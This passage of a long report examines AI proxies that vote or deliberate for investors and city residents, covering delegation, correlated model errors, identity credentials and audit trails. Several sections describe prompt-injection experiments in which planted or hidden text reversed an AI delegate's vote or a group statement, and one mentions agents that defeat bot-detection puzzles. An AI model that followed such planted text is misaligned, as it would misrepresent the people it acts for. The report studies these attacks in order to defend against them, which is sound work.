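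Keeping the probabilities gives a better estimate of what the investors want as a group, if the model's confidence is accurate. But it records the dentist as 40 per cent in favour, a position he may never have held. The fund could avoid some of this problem by splitting its shares in proportion to support, which the design also permits, or by asking the dentist.

The main safeguard is that the investor receives a notice of each vote with the reasons for it, and can correct a misunderstanding or add something the representative did not know. This is sensible, but investors would soon stop reading notices of hundreds of votes, and few of Habermolt's users ever revised an opinion. Fulay and colleagues suggest drawing attention to unexpected decisions and to proposals that touch on an investor's core values, which would help if the software could identify them. They also warn that votes could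 become unstable if many representatives react alike.

The paper offers a design and a research agenda but reports no test of its own. It recommends first checking predictions against real investors' votes, then running pilots with fund managers. It compares AI representatives with investor assemblies, in which about 150 randomly chosen investors would deliberate and write guidelines for the fund manager. An assembly lets a few people reconsider their views, while AI representatives would cover every investor but leave their views largely unchanged. An assembly could also study the hard questions and the AI representatives could then consult its conclusions.

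Some of the paper's optimism needs more evidence. It describes AI representatives as "cheap, instantaneous, scalable, and incorruptible", but it is doubtful that they are incorruptible.

### Delegates in blockchain organisations

Some online organisations could let software vote more easily than a fund could. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its rules and often its money in programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. Members usually vote in proportion to the tokens they hold, and many DAOs let them delegate those votes. A delegate needs only control of a digital account, so a program can be one without being on an electoral roll or approved by a company secretary. Members face many proposals a month, and few have time to read them.

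NEAR, a blockchain network, is building AI delegates for DAOs, according to Hall. He gives no example of one that has cast a vote, so the project shows interest in AI delegates but does not yet show how well they work. The risk depends on what a delegate is allowed to do. One that only sends a member recommendations is an adviser, even if its developers call it a delegate. One that controls a member's voting rights could help approve a payment that a program then makes automatically, and the organisation might have no practical way to get the money back. A delay between the vote and the payment would give members time to object.

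### How misleading text reversed a vote

Hall, a political scientist, tested an AI delegate on himself. He worked with Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, to write down his views on how companies should be run, including a preference for transparency and a suspicion of concentrated power. He then gave the delegate a deliberately difficult case, a shareholder proposal that Microsoft report on the risks its AI products might pose to human rights. The delegate recommended voting no, which was Hall's own position, and gave the same reasons he would have.

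Hall then inserted misleading text that a human reader would not have noticed, and the delegate recommended voting yes, although neither his views nor the substance of the proposal had changed. Reversing the recommendation took him about ten minutes. This technique is called prompt injection, which means planting text in an AI system's input to change what the system does. Hall found that good models often recognise such text and object to it, but not always.

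One reversal on one proposal shows that the attack can work, but not how often. The model is also a year old, and newer models may resist the same text. Neither point helps the nurse much, because an attacker can test many versions in private and publish only one that works.

Hall's second system imitated ISS. He wrote instructions based on the firm's principles, gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, and compared its recommendations with the firm's on 35 real shareholder proposals. With the right instructions, they agreed on over 90 per cent. He appears to have adjusted the instructions while looking at the same proposals, so the system might do worse on new ones. Agreement changed noticeably when he emphasised long-term shareholder value instead of accountability to stakeholders. Whoever chooses those few words therefore makes some of the decisions, so a fund or a city should treat them as part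 of its voting policy and publish them.

The imitation of ISS was harder to sway than a model without detailed instructions. But Hall still reversed its position on a proposal that Disney report on its diversity programmes, this time using visible text that presented the subject as a priority for large investors. In both experiments, unsupported claims about who was in favour influenced the system. Hall recommends instructing the model to focus on what a proposal would require, and alerting the user when small changes in wording reverse the recommendation. Until such defences improve, he would use AI as one adviser among several and would not let it vote unsupervised.

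The effect on how proposals are written may outlast any particular weakness. Hall imagines a California ballot measure in 2028 whose sponsors have tested its wording against the leading models, much as companies now write web pages for search engines. The text need not contain anything hidden or false. Campaigns have always chosen their words to please voters, who read in many different ways, but a phrase that persuades one widely used model influences everyone who relies on it.

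### Attacks on a group's statement

Hall misled a system that served one person, whereas Gudiño-Rosero tested what happens when one participant attacks a model that writes a statement for a whole group. He used opinions from a British deliberation experiment in which groups of about five people answered questions such as whether Scotland should leave the UK. In each test he replaced one person's opinion with text meant to steer the model, then checked whether the group's statement had switched between agreement, disagreement and an unclear position.

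Evenly divided groups were the most vulnerable. Attacks in favour of a policy turned 79.2 per cent of unclear statements into agreement, compared with 58 per cent of statements that had opposed the policy. Attacks against a policy followed the same pattern at lower rates. A small part of this may be arithmetic, since removing one real opinion from a group split two against two leaves a majority. But the attacks mostly moved statements in the direction the attacker wanted, and attackers also have the most reason to target close decisions.

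Text that gave the model orders or said that agreement was impossible worked better than emotional appeals, invented experts or false statistics. This suggests that the models' main weakness was that they confused opinions they were supposed to summarise with instructions they were supposed to follow. In nearly all the models, attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those favouring left-wing pro-independence parties.

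Gudiño-Rosero then added defences one at a time to Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The misalignment rate is the share of statements that ended up with the wrong stance under attack.

| Defence | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector removes suspected attacks | 47.7% |
| Software also reduces each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Training also teaches the model to tally the stances before it writes | 20.2% |

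The detector caught over 99 per cent of the attacks and flagged no genuine opinions, yet the rate fell by only about ten points. Most of the remaining errors probably came from the small model's poor counting, which is why the training helped so much. Giving an untrained model a calculator lowered the rate to 29.6 per cent. A city that only needs to know what the majority wants should leave the count to ordinary software and use a language model, if at all, to explain the result.

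The full set of defences changed the stance of about 15 per cent of statements even when there was no attack. Reducing opinions to a list can also remove the qualification that mattered most to the person who wrote it. The tests covered only attacks written in ordinary language, while real attackers could study any published detector and write text that evades it.

A proxy has the same weakness as the model that writes for the group, because it must read what other people have written. The nurse's proxy reads the city's project descriptions and other residents' compromise plans. On a platform like Habermolt, where every agent can read every opinion, one hostile participant could target all the proxies at once. The nurse's supplier should therefore enforce the limits in her mandate with ordinary code outside the language model. If her mandate requires her approval to give lighting fewer than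 40 points, the software should refuse to submit 39 without it, whatever the model has read. Misleading text could still change the proxy's arguments, but this check would limit the damage.

### Shares and citizens' votes

The lessons about manipulation apply almost unchanged to public votes, because interested parties write ballot measures and consultation papers just as they write shareholder proposals, and a proxy has to read them. Cities can also use fund law as a model for mandates that cover only some subjects, with disclosure and consent when the arrangement changes.

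The case for delegation is much harder to transfer to civic decisions. A fund's investors share at least one aim, earning money, so a manager acting as a trustee can defend an unpopular vote by its effect on the value of the shares. The nurse and the parent who wants a playground have no such common measure. Investors who dislike the manager's votes can also sell their stake quickly, which is much easier than moving house to escape a city's decisions.

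Shares are also property, and their owners can give up the vote for income. When a fund lends out its shares, the borrower normally gets the votes. J.P. Morgan Asset Management expects that voting would usually not be worth the lost lending fees. A citizen who rented out her ballot would be committing a crime. In the fund that Fulay and colleagues describe, the dentist's prediction counts for six times as much as the nurse's because he invested six times as much. A city using the same formula would have to weight every resident equally, and some of the inequality would return if a supplier offered wealthier customers a more persuasive agent.

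Fund managers keep a record of every vote they cast, and American funds publish theirs. Investors can compare those votes with the manager's policy and notice when an AI tool starts voting oddly. Nobody can make that comparison in a secret ballot, so a public authority that adopted similar proxies for one would lose the check that most helps in supervising them.

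## How delegation concentrates influence

Two proxy advisers came to influence a large share of company votes because thousands of fund managers each found it convenient to rely on them. Citizens who delegate their votes can concentrate influence in the same way, even when no company is involved and everyone is free to take their vote back. Influence could also become concentrated with AI proxies, even if each person has their own, because many of those proxies may run on the same model.

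### How votes pile up

In liquid democracy, a delegate can pass on the votes she receives. Suppose the nurse belongs to a tenants' association with nine members. She gives her vote to a neighbour, who passes both their votes to a bus driver. Two other tenants also choose the bus driver. Counting his own, he now holds five of the nine votes, enough to decide every yes-or-no question alone, though only three people chose him. The nurse, who chose only her neighbour, may not know that he has her vote. If she takes it back, he drops to four votes and needs another member's support to win.

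Concentrating votes can make a group's decisions worse even when everyone delegates to someone with better judgement. Suppose 101 residents independently judge a question with a right answer, such as whether new lights would reduce accidents on the school road, and each is right 60 per cent of the time. Their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, because it fails only when at least 51 of them are wrong. If they all delegate to one engineer who is right 70 per cent of the time, the risk of a wrong decision rises from about 2 per cent to 30 per cent.

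The problem is that a single engineer holds the delegated votes. If the residents spread their votes evenly over 31 equally good engineers who judge independently, the majority is right about 99 per cent of the time, slightly more often than if everyone votes. With 11 engineers, the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time, so delegation helps only if there are enough delegates.

This arithmetic does not apply when residents want different things, as the nurse and the parent who wants a playground do. In such cases, it matters more whether delegates share the wishes of the people they represent.

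### Two German platforms

The German Pirate Party used a liquid democracy program called LiquidFeedback to find out what its members thought. Members could delegate their votes on all issues, on one subject area or on a single issue, and everyone could see each member's votes under a pseudonym. In *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, Kling, Kunegis and colleagues (2015) analysed nearly half a million votes cast between 2010 and 2013. The platform had 13,836 registered users, who made 14,964 delegations.

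Most voters held no delegated votes, while 38 held more than 100 at some point, and the inequality grew over time. *In Defense of Fluid Democracy* (Halpern, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) describes a linguistics professor who collected so many delegated votes that, according to Der Spiegel, his "vote was like a decree".

These "super-voters" used their power sparingly. Kling and colleagues found that about 85 per cent of results would have been the same without the delegated votes, and that powerful members reversed results only about a third as often as they could have. They attribute this restraint to public voting, the threat of instant recall and members' careful choice of delegates. Still, 15 per cent of several thousand proposals is a lot of decisions. The comparison also assumes that people who delegated would not otherwise have voted, though some might have.

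Shared opinions seem to explain little about members' choice of delegate. Members had voted the same way as their future delegates 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for two random members. Many delegates must have acted as trustees, whether or not anyone had asked them to. The party also argued about whether a system with super-voters was democratic, and many users became inactive. Concentration can therefore damage a system's legitimacy even when it changes few results.

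Friesland, a district in north-west Germany, adapted the same software for its residents in November 2012 and had the opposite problem. Anyone aged 16 or over could vote or delegate on district matters through LiquidFriesland. The results were not legally binding, but councillors promised to take them into account. By May 2013 the platform had 473 active accounts, but no more than 50 people took part in any final vote. On average, 22 people voted on residents' proposals and 28 on the administration's. The district closed the platform in April 2016, then reopened it that December for submitting ideas and complaints.

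The option to delegate evidently did not attract people who were too busy to vote. Low turnout also makes it easier for influence to concentrate. With 22 voters, someone who collected 24 delegations could have outvoted everyone else.

### When delegation improves a decision

Kahng, Mackenzie and Procaccia reached a pessimistic result in 2018, even though they assumed that people delegate only to someone they know who is more likely to be right. As Halpern and colleagues explain, they proved that no rule relying only on a voter's own acquaintances can both make the group more accurate than direct voting in some cases and never make a large group noticeably less accurate. For example, if everyone in a town knows the same slightly better-informed doctor, a rule might tell each resident to delegate to her. That is good advice for each resident, but the town's decision then depends on her judgment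 alone.

Halpern and colleagues reply that this depends on who knows whom. In their models, any voter may delegate to any other, and more competent people are less likely to delegate, more likely to receive votes, or both. They prove that the largest number of votes held by one person then stays small compared with the electorate, and that delegation meets both conditions. In two of the three models, this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of voters, so making the electorate a thousand times larger raises the limit by only a fixed amount.

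The disagreement is over whether fame attracts delegated votes. In Halpern and colleagues' models, two equally competent people are equally likely to receive a vote, whereas a professor whom every party member has heard of attracts far more votes than an equally able stranger. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulates delegation in Aarau's budget vote, but it has to assume how strongly voters favour delegates who are already popular, because nobody has measured this. A widely advertised AI model would be more like the well-known professor, attracting more votes than an equally capable model that few voters have heard of.

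### Why people delegate too much

People may delegate too much even where some delegation would help. Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?* with 300 participants, mostly students. Groups of 5 or 15 had to guess which of two boxes held a prize. Each member got a private hint and knew how reliable it was. One in every five members was an expert, whose hint was right 70 per cent of the time, while the other members' hints were right between 50 and 70 per cent of the time. In some sessions the non-experts could delegate to an expert, and in others they could abstain.

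Their theory shows that a little delegation beats having everyone vote, but the gain is small:

| Group of five, one expert | Chance of a right decision |
|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 71.7% |
| Non-experts delegate only if their hint is right less than about 54% of the time | 73.1% |
| All non-experts delegate | 70% |

The theory recommends that non-experts delegate about one time in five, but participants delegated between two and three and a half times as often. Voting with delegation was right less often than simple majority voting in three of four comparisons, though the differences were not statistically significant. The researchers then used the data to simulate the experiment 100,000 times. In about two thirds of the simulations, majority voting was right more often on decisions where the two methods disagreed.

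People abstained about as often as they should have, and abstention did at least as well as majority voting. Mooers and colleagues suggest that this is because deciding whether to abstain makes people think about the whole group, while deciding whether to delegate leads them to compare themselves with the expert. Someone who learns that her hint is 55 per cent reliable and an expert's is 70 per cent may therefore delegate. That would be right if they were the only two voters, but she can easily forget that everyone else is making the same comparison.

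In a second experiment, nobody knew exactly how accurate they or the experts were. The researchers showed 550 people online a cloud of moving dots for one second and asked which way most of the orderly ones were going. People still delegated much more often than they abstained, and in the simulations majority voting again beat delegation in groups of 5, 15 and 125.

The results may not carry over to a city budget, because the questions had right answers, the experts really were better at answering them, and participants could not discuss anything. But a supplier of AI proxies could easily encourage the same mistake by advertising that its agent knows the budget better than the customer does. Even if that is true of every customer, the city may make worse decisions if they all believe it. The results for abstention give another reason for a proxy to leave a question blank when its owner has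 no view, since residents who do have one then count for more.

### One model behind many proxies

If one supplier's model runs most of the AI proxies and they tend to make the same mistakes, the model has much of the influence of a delegate who has accumulated thousands of votes, even though each proxy casts only one.

A standard formula shows how much variety is left:

effective number of independent voices = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

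Here *n* is the number of proxies and *r* is the correlation between their errors. An error is any departure from what the represented person would have chosen. *r* is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when all the proxies always make the same error.

The formula comes from the statistics of averages. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance, a measure of how widely they spread, by *n*. When errors are correlated, the part they share does not cancel out, so the variance of the average falls only to (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n* of one proxy's variance. The effective number is how many independent proxies would give an equally reliable average. For 1,000 proxies with *r* at 0.1, it is 1,000 / 100.9, or about ten.

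| Number of proxies | *r* = 0.01 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 9 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 10 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Signing up more residents soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent proxies can never exceed 1/*r*. Suppose each proxy typically gives lighting 10 points more or fewer than its owner would. If the errors were independent, the average over 1,000 proxies would typically be off by 0.3 points. If the correlation between errors, *r*, were 0.1, the average would typically be off by about 3 points, which could decide whether the lighting is funded.

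The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, since nobody seems to have measured *r* for proxies in a civic decision. A city could estimate it by asking volunteers many questions, putting the same questions to their proxies, and checking whether the proxies' errors were correlated. One question would not be enough, because a shared error on a single ballot looks like a swing in opinion. Similar answers do not prove that *r* is high either, because a thousand residents may all think the road is too dark.

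Proxies may share more errors after a discussion than before it. Anthis and colleagues cite research in which agents given different political positions drifted towards the underlying model's leanings as they debated, and other work in which groups of agents developed biases that none of them had alone.

People's errors are also correlated when they read the same newspaper or believe the same rumour. *Liquid democracy under vote correlation* (Gilbert, Schmid and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Pivato, which found that a group can still judge reliably if the average correlation becomes small enough as the group grows. That is plausible in a city whose newcomers bring new sources of information, but less so if each newcomer signs up for the same model.

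#### Errors that arrive all at once

Gilbert and colleagues study what happens when public information, such as an audit or a misleading report, arrives after people delegate but before the vote. They prove that choosing delegates by their average accuracy can then make a group less accurate.

Suppose the 101 residents are each right 60 per cent of the time whatever they read, so their majority is right 98 per cent of the time. Their proxies are each right 90 per cent of the time normally, but only 40 per cent of the time when a misleading report is circulating, which happens in half of all votes. On average, each proxy is right 65 per cent of the time, more often than its owner. But the proxies' majority is right only about half the time, because it is almost always right normally and almost always wrong after a misleading report.

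In this example *r* is about 0.27, so the formula for independent voices counts the 101 proxies as between three and four, whose majority would be right around 70 per cent of the time. The real figure is lower because the proxies all fail at the same time. Before a city admits a model, it should therefore test it under bad conditions, including the planted text that reversed Hall's delegate, and not rely on its average score.

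### How instructions change an agent's influence

Shared errors can distort any vote that proxies cast. When proxies deliberate, some can also gain more influence than others. Anthis and colleagues also ran an experiment in which agents represented 368 invented people. It produced 5,947 discussions, not counting 53 lost because models refused to discuss biological research. As in their test with 746 people, five agents argued over a budget in each discussion and the policy writer drafted the result.

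The researchers randomly varied the length of each agent's messages (from about 5 to 100 words), how cooperative it was, and how far it relied on logic or on personal appeals. They also varied whether it stated its person's preferences in numbers, when it spoke, and which of five companies' models it ran on. They measured influence by how similar the final budget was to the one the represented person wanted:

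similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If the nurse wants to divide her points 50, 30, 10 and 10 and the group settles on 40, 20, 20 and 20, the four differences add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

Agents had more influence when they wrote more, cooperated less, stated numbers or spoke later. Logical argument made no significant difference compared with emotional appeals. Claude Opus 5 gave its people more influence than the other models did, and Mistral Large gave them less. The researchers then ran another 6,000 discussions using only Google's Gemini models, which confirmed the effects of everything except the choice of company and gave their size:

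| Change | Gain in similarity |
|---|---|
| 10 more words per message | 0.36 points |
| One step less cooperative on a ten-step scale | 0.34 points |
| Stating preferences in numbers | 2.45 points |
| Speaking one place later | 0.44 points |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.28 points |

These effects are small, but so is the benefit of taking part at all. When a person had an agent in the discussion, the final budget was only 6.2 points closer to their wishes than when they had none. If the effects simply add up, an agent that writes 100 words instead of 5 and is as uncooperative as possible instead of as cooperative as possible gains about 6.5 points. Two lines of instructions would then shift the budget about as much as having an agent at all.

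Agents that exaggerated their people's preferences gained no more than agents that stated them accurately. Speaking order probably matters because the policy writer revises its draft at the end of each round, right after the last messages. A different policy writer might be less influenced by length or position. The experiment also mixed long-winded agents with terse ones and stubborn agents with agreeable ones, so it does not show what happens when everyone chooses the settings that gained the most influence. The advantages might cancel out, and the discussions might only become longer and more bad-tempered.

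### Equal votes and unequal agents

"One person, one vote" gives people an equal vote but not an equal say in the discussion beforehand. In human meetings, people with higher status tend to speak more, and men often speak more than women. Agents that write under aliases and each send one message per round remove some of this inequality. For example, a nurse's proxy will not lose an argument because the nurse looks tired or has an accent.

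Proxies bring a different inequality, because the residents who can afford advice on how to instruct an agent may gain the most influence. Suppose a property developer wants the city to build the playground beside its new flats, and three of its managers live in the city. The developer pays a consultant to write instructions for their agents, while the nurse uses a free agent that its supplier made brief and polite. Each of the four has 100 points, but the managers' agents will probably move the compromise closer to what the developer wants.

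The choice of model may matter less than knowing what to tell it. Stating a preference in numbers is free, and it increased influence by more than the difference between the most and least influential Gemini models. Gaps in influence that come from instructions are easier to close, since a city could publish the useful settings or apply them to everyone. But models from different companies differed more than those within the Gemini family, and a supplier that discovers how to make its agents more influential has a strong incentive to charge for it.

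Some differences in influence are fair. A parent whose child was hit by a car at the bus stop may have more to say than someone who never uses it, and could reasonably want an agent that is slow to compromise. But anyone can instruct an agent to behave as if it represented that parent. In Anthis and colleagues' other experiment, 80 per cent of people were at least moderately worried that participants could manipulate a discussion in such ways.

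This problem is much smaller for a proxy that only casts a vote, because no instruction can make one vote count twice. If a city cannot make agents' influence roughly equal, it could let them submit points but not bargain.

### Remedies and what they cost

Limits on speaking are the most direct way to make agents' influence more equal. A city could give each agent the same number of words, and Anthis and colleagues suggest a budget of turns that an agent can use at any time. Nobody has tested how well such limits work. They would penalise residents whose situations take longer to explain, and they would not reduce the influence of stubborn agents. Random speaking order is fair over many discussions, but one agent still speaks last in each. It would be better to give the policy writer all of a round's messages together, in an order that changes each time it reads them. That would take more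 computing and make the exchange less like a conversation. The city could also require every agent to state its points in numbers, as long as residents without a view on a project could leave it blank.

A choice of providers reduces shared errors. Suppose 1,000 proxies are spread equally over five models, and the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.1 for proxies on the same model and 0 for proxies on different models. The effective number of voices is then about 48, compared with 10 if all the proxies used one model. It drops to about 15 if one model has 80 per cent of the users and the other four have 5 per cent each. With equal shares, it drops to about 16 if errors correlate at 0.05 between models, as they might if companies train on much the same text. Apps with different names may also run on the same model, so the benefit depends on the models' market shares and on real differences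 between them.

Offering several models also makes residents' influence less equal. If everyone used one model, no one would gain influence from having a better one, but everyone would share its errors. With five models, the errors would differ, but residents with more persuasive models would have more influence. Others would then have a reason to switch to the most persuasive model, which would bring back the concentration that the choice was supposed to prevent. The city would also have to test and connect five systems instead of one.

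A public option would be a free agent that any resident could use, with settings as effective as those of paid agents. It would help people who cannot pay or do not know what to ask for. The city would have to fund it and keep improving it, because if it fell behind paid agents, the city would be endorsing a weaker voice for poorer residents. If it were popular, it could become the single model behind most proxies. It would also put the city in charge of software that represents residents in dealings with the city, including those who oppose the mayor. An independent body with its own budget could run it and offer several models, but each of these measures would add to the cost.

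Caps on delegation work best between humans. Kahng and colleagues proved that delegation becomes safe if no one may hold more than a certain number of votes, but that number grows more slowly than the square root of the logarithm of the electorate's size, which is still below four for a million voters. As a rough guide, the proof supports caps close to the two proxies that French and Dutch law allow. A cap turns away voters whose chosen delegate is full, which limits the free choice that liquid democracy is supposed to offer. It also requires someone to keep a central record of who delegated to whom. A popular delegate can get around a cap by publishing her choices for others to copy.

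Some gentler methods spread votes among more delegates. *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy* (2018) aims to balance power so that more voices are heard. As Halpern and colleagues describe its method, each voter names several acceptable delegates, and a central system chooses among them to keep the most votes held by any one delegate as low as possible. A voter may therefore get her second choice. *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy*, by Zhang and Grossi, lets voters split one vote among several delegates. This can make the group more accurate if a central planner arranges the shares, but it gives each voter several delegates to watch.

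A cap on votes per delegate is useless for AI proxies because each proxy casts only one vote. A city would instead have to cap the share of proxies that run on any one model, say at 20 per cent, and turn away residents who signed up after the model they trusted had reached the cap. It would also have to decide whether a lightly retrained copy counts as a different model, and suppliers would have a strong incentive to argue that it does.

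## Auditing a proxy without exposing the vote

A city can cap each model's share of proxies only if it knows which model every proxy runs on, and a supplier close to the cap has a reason to misreport which model it uses. The city therefore needs a way to check suppliers' claims, as do the nurse and the parent who loses the playground.

An audit has to establish whether a real, eligible person authorised the agent, whether the agent stayed within its mandate, and whether it represented that person faithfully. Passing one of these tests is little evidence of passing the others. For example, someone who stole the nurse's login might send the city the same opinion she holds, and an agent she properly authorised might follow every rule in its mandate and still misunderstand her.

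### Checking who sent the agent

Many people let an agent act for them by giving it their password. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a common standard for logging in to websites, warns that nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the person's in an audit log. If the nurse's proxy logged in to the city's website as her and gave up her library hours, the city could not tell afterwards which of them had done it.

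South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, would give the agent credentials of its own. They extend the existing standards that let a calendar app read someone's flight bookings without knowing her airline password. In the budget consultation, their design would work like this:

1. The nurse proves her identity to an identity provider, such as a state digital identity service. The provider issues an ID token, a small signed file with information about her.
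2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which identifies it and can list its model and known limitations.
3. She signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens and sets out what the agent may do and until when.
4. The agent presents the tokens to the city along with her opinion.
5. The city checks that the signatures are genuine, that the delegation has not expired or been cancelled, and that it covers this act. If any check fails, the city refuses the submission.

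Each signature relies on a pair of very large numbers called keys. The nurse's phone signs with a private key that it never reveals. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that her phone signed the token and that nobody has altered it since. The agent should also have to prove that it holds a key of its own. Otherwise a thief could copy the token and use it. Many current tokens have this weakness, according to *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

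With such tokens, the South Coast air agency could have checked 20,000 signatures by computer instead of writing to 172 people and hearing back from five. But a valid signature shows only that someone used the nurse's key. Her brother might have picked up her unlocked phone, or she might have signed without reading. The identity provider may know her name but not her address, so the city would still have to confirm that she is a resident.

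#### Proving personhood without giving a name

Sometimes a city only needs to know that each submission comes from a different real person. Puzzles that ask visitors to pick out traffic lights no longer establish this. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that get past such tests and avoid the mouse and scrolling patterns that used to reveal that a visitor was software.

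A personhood credential is a proposed replacement. An issuer checks, perhaps using a passport or an iris scan, that someone is a real person who does not already have a credential, and gives her one. She can prove to a website that she holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website sees a pseudonym that stays the same within one consultation, so she cannot register twice, but changes between consultations, so nobody can link her submissions across them.

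This stops a company from inventing 20,000 residents, but not from paying real ones for their credentials. It also excludes people who cannot meet the issuer's requirements, such as a homeless resident without papers. The credential would need to be combined with proof of residence, because not every person is eligible.

#### What identity checks cost in privacy

In South and colleagues' main design, services can verify tokens through the identity provider, so the provider could keep a list of every consultation the nurse has sent an agent to. Even without her opinions, that list could be revealing if it included hearings on an abortion clinic or a mosque.

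South and colleagues discuss an alternative called selective disclosure, in which the nurse shows only the facts that a service needs. The city would learn only that she is an adult resident. They warn that these credentials have less mature support for routine functions such as cancellation, and expect a mix of the two approaches to be most practical.

Anonymity also makes later checks harder. If the city cannot connect a submission to the nurse, it cannot ask her whether she sent it, and she would have to come forward herself. An independent body could keep the list matching names to pseudonyms and consult it only when someone disputes a submission, but residents would have to trust it not to leak the list.

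Pattison and colleagues argue that agents should state their purpose and who authorised them, and that websites should disclose how they treat agents. Disclosure by websites matters here because they often block agents secretly. A city that rejects a token should tell the nurse why, or she may believe that her proxy's opinion was received when the software had discarded it.

#### The state of American standards

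No American standard yet covers AI agents that act for citizens. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how an agent could prove its authority, how to link its actions to a human's authorisation, and how to keep tamper-proof logs. But the project would begin with agents inside businesses, which can control both the agents and the systems they use. Public-facing and individual agents might follow.

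The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). In mid-November, NCCoE was still requesting comments on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the federal government's term for AI). The FIDO Alliance, an industry group, is working separately on tying consumers' agents to their owners, and *Back to the Future* describes that work as in its early phases.

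A city could still build a system from existing parts. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting login tokens from misuse, and the standards that South and colleagues extend are already used across the internet. But each city might build a different system, and each supplier would then have to connect to all of them, which would favour the largest suppliers.

### What the record should contain

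To check whether an agent kept to its mandate, an auditor must compare each act with the mandate in force at the time and with what the agent had read, so the audit trail needs an entry for every act. Suppose the nurse's proxy is about to support a compromise plan that lights the whole school road but shortens library hours. Her mandate requires it to ask her first.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
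| Entry number | 7, with the fingerprint of entry 6 |
| Mandate | Version 2, signed 1 March, ends 21 March |
| Agent | Northside Civic, model 4.1, instructions version 12 |
| Material read | Project descriptions of 3 March; compromise plan C of 11 March; memory file version 5 (fingerprint of each) |
| Output | Lighting raised from 50 to 60 points, library cut from 30 to 20, others unchanged at 10 each |
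| Limits checked | Lighting at least 40: met. Library hours given up: approval required |
| Human confirmation | Asked 12 March, 14:05; approved 13 March, 07:40, after seeing the old and new points side by side |
| Time submitted | 13 March, 07:41 |
| Explanation | The agent's own account of the change, marked as unverified |

The fingerprints are hashes, short codes that software computes from a file. Changing one letter of the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct a long file from its code. The city can therefore store the hash of the nurse's memory file without reading the file. If she later complains, she can give the file to an auditor, who can check that it is the one the agent used.

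Each entry also includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who altered entry 6 would break the link with entry 7. The supplier could still rewrite the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash to an outside body every day. A supplier might also never log an embarrassing act. The city can catch such omissions by matching every submission it received with an entry in the log.

Online payments already use some of this. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which records a user's authorisation as a signed mandate and ties it to the transaction's contents with a hash. If the city tied the nurse's approval to the exact text she saw, her supplier could not obtain approval for one opinion and submit another. The paper's own protocol issues single-use credentials, which would stop an agent from submitting her points twice.

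Ordinary software can enforce the 40-point limit, but it cannot reliably check an instruction such as "don't sound hostile to the library". South and colleagues consider plain-language instructions too ambiguous to rely on alone, so they would have a language model translate such instructions into precise rules for the user to review. The nurse would approve the rules before the agent acted, and the auditor would later check the agent's actions against them.

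Some breaches appear only when an auditor looks at several acts together. If the mandate lets the agent move two points without asking, the agent could move 20 points in ten steps. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes Bounded Agents, a system that records an agent's actions and rejects prohibited combinations. The nurse's mandate should limit the total change as well as each step.

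An auditor may also want to run the agent again on the same material, which requires the supplier to keep model 4.1 available until the complaints period ends. Even then, the result may differ, because language model output is often partly random. Running the agent 20 times would at least show whether the recorded output was typical.

### Asking the person and the proxy the same questions

The auditor can check whether a proxy represents the nurse only by comparing its answers with her own, because even a complete log shows only that it followed every rule. This comparison needs held-out questions, which do not appear in her interview or the proxy's memory and which the supplier has not seen. She and the proxy answer them separately, and she should not see its answers first because they might influence hers.

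Suppose the auditor draws 59 questions at random from a large pool and finds no mismatch. If the true error rate on that pool were 5 per cent, the chance of this result would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate on such questions is below 5 per cent. To show that it is below 1 per cent, the auditor would need 299 questions without a mismatch. If the auditor is willing to accept one mismatch, the test for a 5 per cent error rate needs 93 questions instead of 59.

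The test covers only the kind of questions in the pool, so a pool about libraries gives no assurance about parking charges. The auditor also has to fix the number of questions beforehand and count every attempt. A proxy with a 5 per cent error rate that took the test 14 times, with fresh questions each time, would have about an even chance of passing at least once, and its supplier could advertise the pass.

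People are also not consistent enough for their proxies to pass. In the study by Park and colleagues, people repeated their own survey answers about 80 per cent of the time after two weeks. At that rate, the nurse would have only about one chance in 500,000 of matching all 59 of her earlier answers. A proxy that matches all 59 has probably faced very easy questions. It would be fairer to ask her everything twice, some weeks apart, and count only the questions she answered the same way both times. "No view" should be one of the permitted answers.

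A city could test each supplier by asking a random sample of its users a few questions each and comparing their answers with their proxies' answers. If 300 users answered one question each and 30 of their proxies got it wrong, the supplier's error rate would be about 10 per cent, give or take 3.4 points. The rate could be much higher for people with unusual views, and measuring it for them would take a sample of similar size for each group. The auditor should also record the direction of every error, since errors that mostly favour one side can reverse a result.

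The sample will be biased if mainly satisfied users reply. The city could pay people to take part, or require proxy users to take an occasional short test. It should also present the test questions in the same form as real consultations, so that a supplier cannot program its agents to take more care during tests.

### Changing the wording

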